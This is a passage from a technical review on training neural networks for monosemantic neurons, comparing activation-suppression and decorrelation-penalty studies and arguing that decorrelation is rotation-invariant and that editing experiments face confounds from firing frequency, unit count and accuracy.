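The reversed method improved the GLUE average by 0.6 points, or 0.9 with tuned settings, and Wang and colleagues report that the improvements across their tasks are statistically significant. But in the largest image model, it only matched ordinary training until they tuned it, and so did the method that raised φ the most. They attribute the tiny changes in φ to a small learning rate. That may be right, but they do not show that the finished networks were much less monosemantic, so the improvement could come from something else. Replacing a strong activation during training also trains the network not to depend on any one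 neuron, which can improve results by itself.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, reply that monosemanticity shows no consistent trend with model size. Using a measure based on each neuron's input weights and offset, they found that the two largest GPT-2 models scored higher than the medium one, but the still larger GPT-Neo scored lower than all three. They also found that preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, raised the same measure in the early layers of GPT-2 models.

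They also added a penalty that pushes the activations in one layer to be less correlated. They use decorrelation as a proxy for monosemanticity, and calculate decorrelation as one minus the cosine similarity between activations on different inputs. The table shows the percentage of Llama 2 7B's answers that another language model judged acceptable. The middle row uses a standard penalty that encourages sparse activations.

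| Training | Toxicity | Reframing negative thoughts | Avoiding flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training alone | 44.0 | 45.6 | 11.1 |
| With sparsity penalty | 50.0 | 47.8 | 13.3 |
| With decorrelation penalty | 56.0 | 53.3 | 22.2 |

These improvements are larger than those of Wang and colleagues, but decorrelation is not a measure of monosemanticity. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents French as (1, 0) and poetry as (0, 1). The cosine is 0, and each neuron carries one feature. If the layer instead uses (0.707, 0.707) and (0.707, −0.707), the cosine is still 0, but both neurons respond to both features. Rotating the activation vectors never changes the cosines between them, so neither the measure nor the penalty depends on whether features line up with neurons.

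The two papers do not contradict each other. Wang and colleagues suppressed unusual activations and tested classification, language understanding and rainfall forecasting. Yan and colleagues added a penalty that made activations less correlated. They tested it in preference training and think it helped by reducing overfitting. Neither group counted how many features each neuron carries or edited the trained networks to see what else would change.

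### What else the training changes

Even an experiment that edited both networks could give a misleading answer, because training for monosemantic units also changes how often they fire. In the main networks of Jermyn and colleagues, each feature appears in 1 of every 64 inputs. Ignoring interference, a neuron that responds to one feature fires on at most 1.6 percent of inputs, while a neuron that responds to most features fires on nearly all of them. Because it fires rarely, the first neuron has the same advantage under ablation that SAE features have over neurons. A neuron that responds to several very rare features would have this advantage too.

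Training methods that increase the number of units also give an editor more units to choose from, which can improve editing even when the units are less pure. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) compared several methods and found that autoencoders that matched the true concepts more closely generally steered more accurately. But when the researchers gave their own autoencoder more latents than there were concepts, steering became more accurate while the match with the true concepts became substantially worse, so anyone who varied only the number of latents would conclude that purity harms steering.

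Differences in accuracy between networks can also produce a false result. A classifier whose accuracy has fallen to 25 percent, like the one trained with the strongest reward for selectivity in the table above, can lose at most 25 points. An edit that lowered an ordinary network's accuracy on other classes by 30 points could not lower this one's by as much, however its units were organised.

The toy networks avoid several of these problems, since they can have the same size, data and loss and need no labels. Jermyn and colleagues also trained versions in which some features are much more common than others, so a neuron for one common feature could fire as often as a neuron for several rare ones. An experimenter could pair such neurons, adjust the edits until they had the same effect on a chosen feature, and measure the change in the other 511 outputs.
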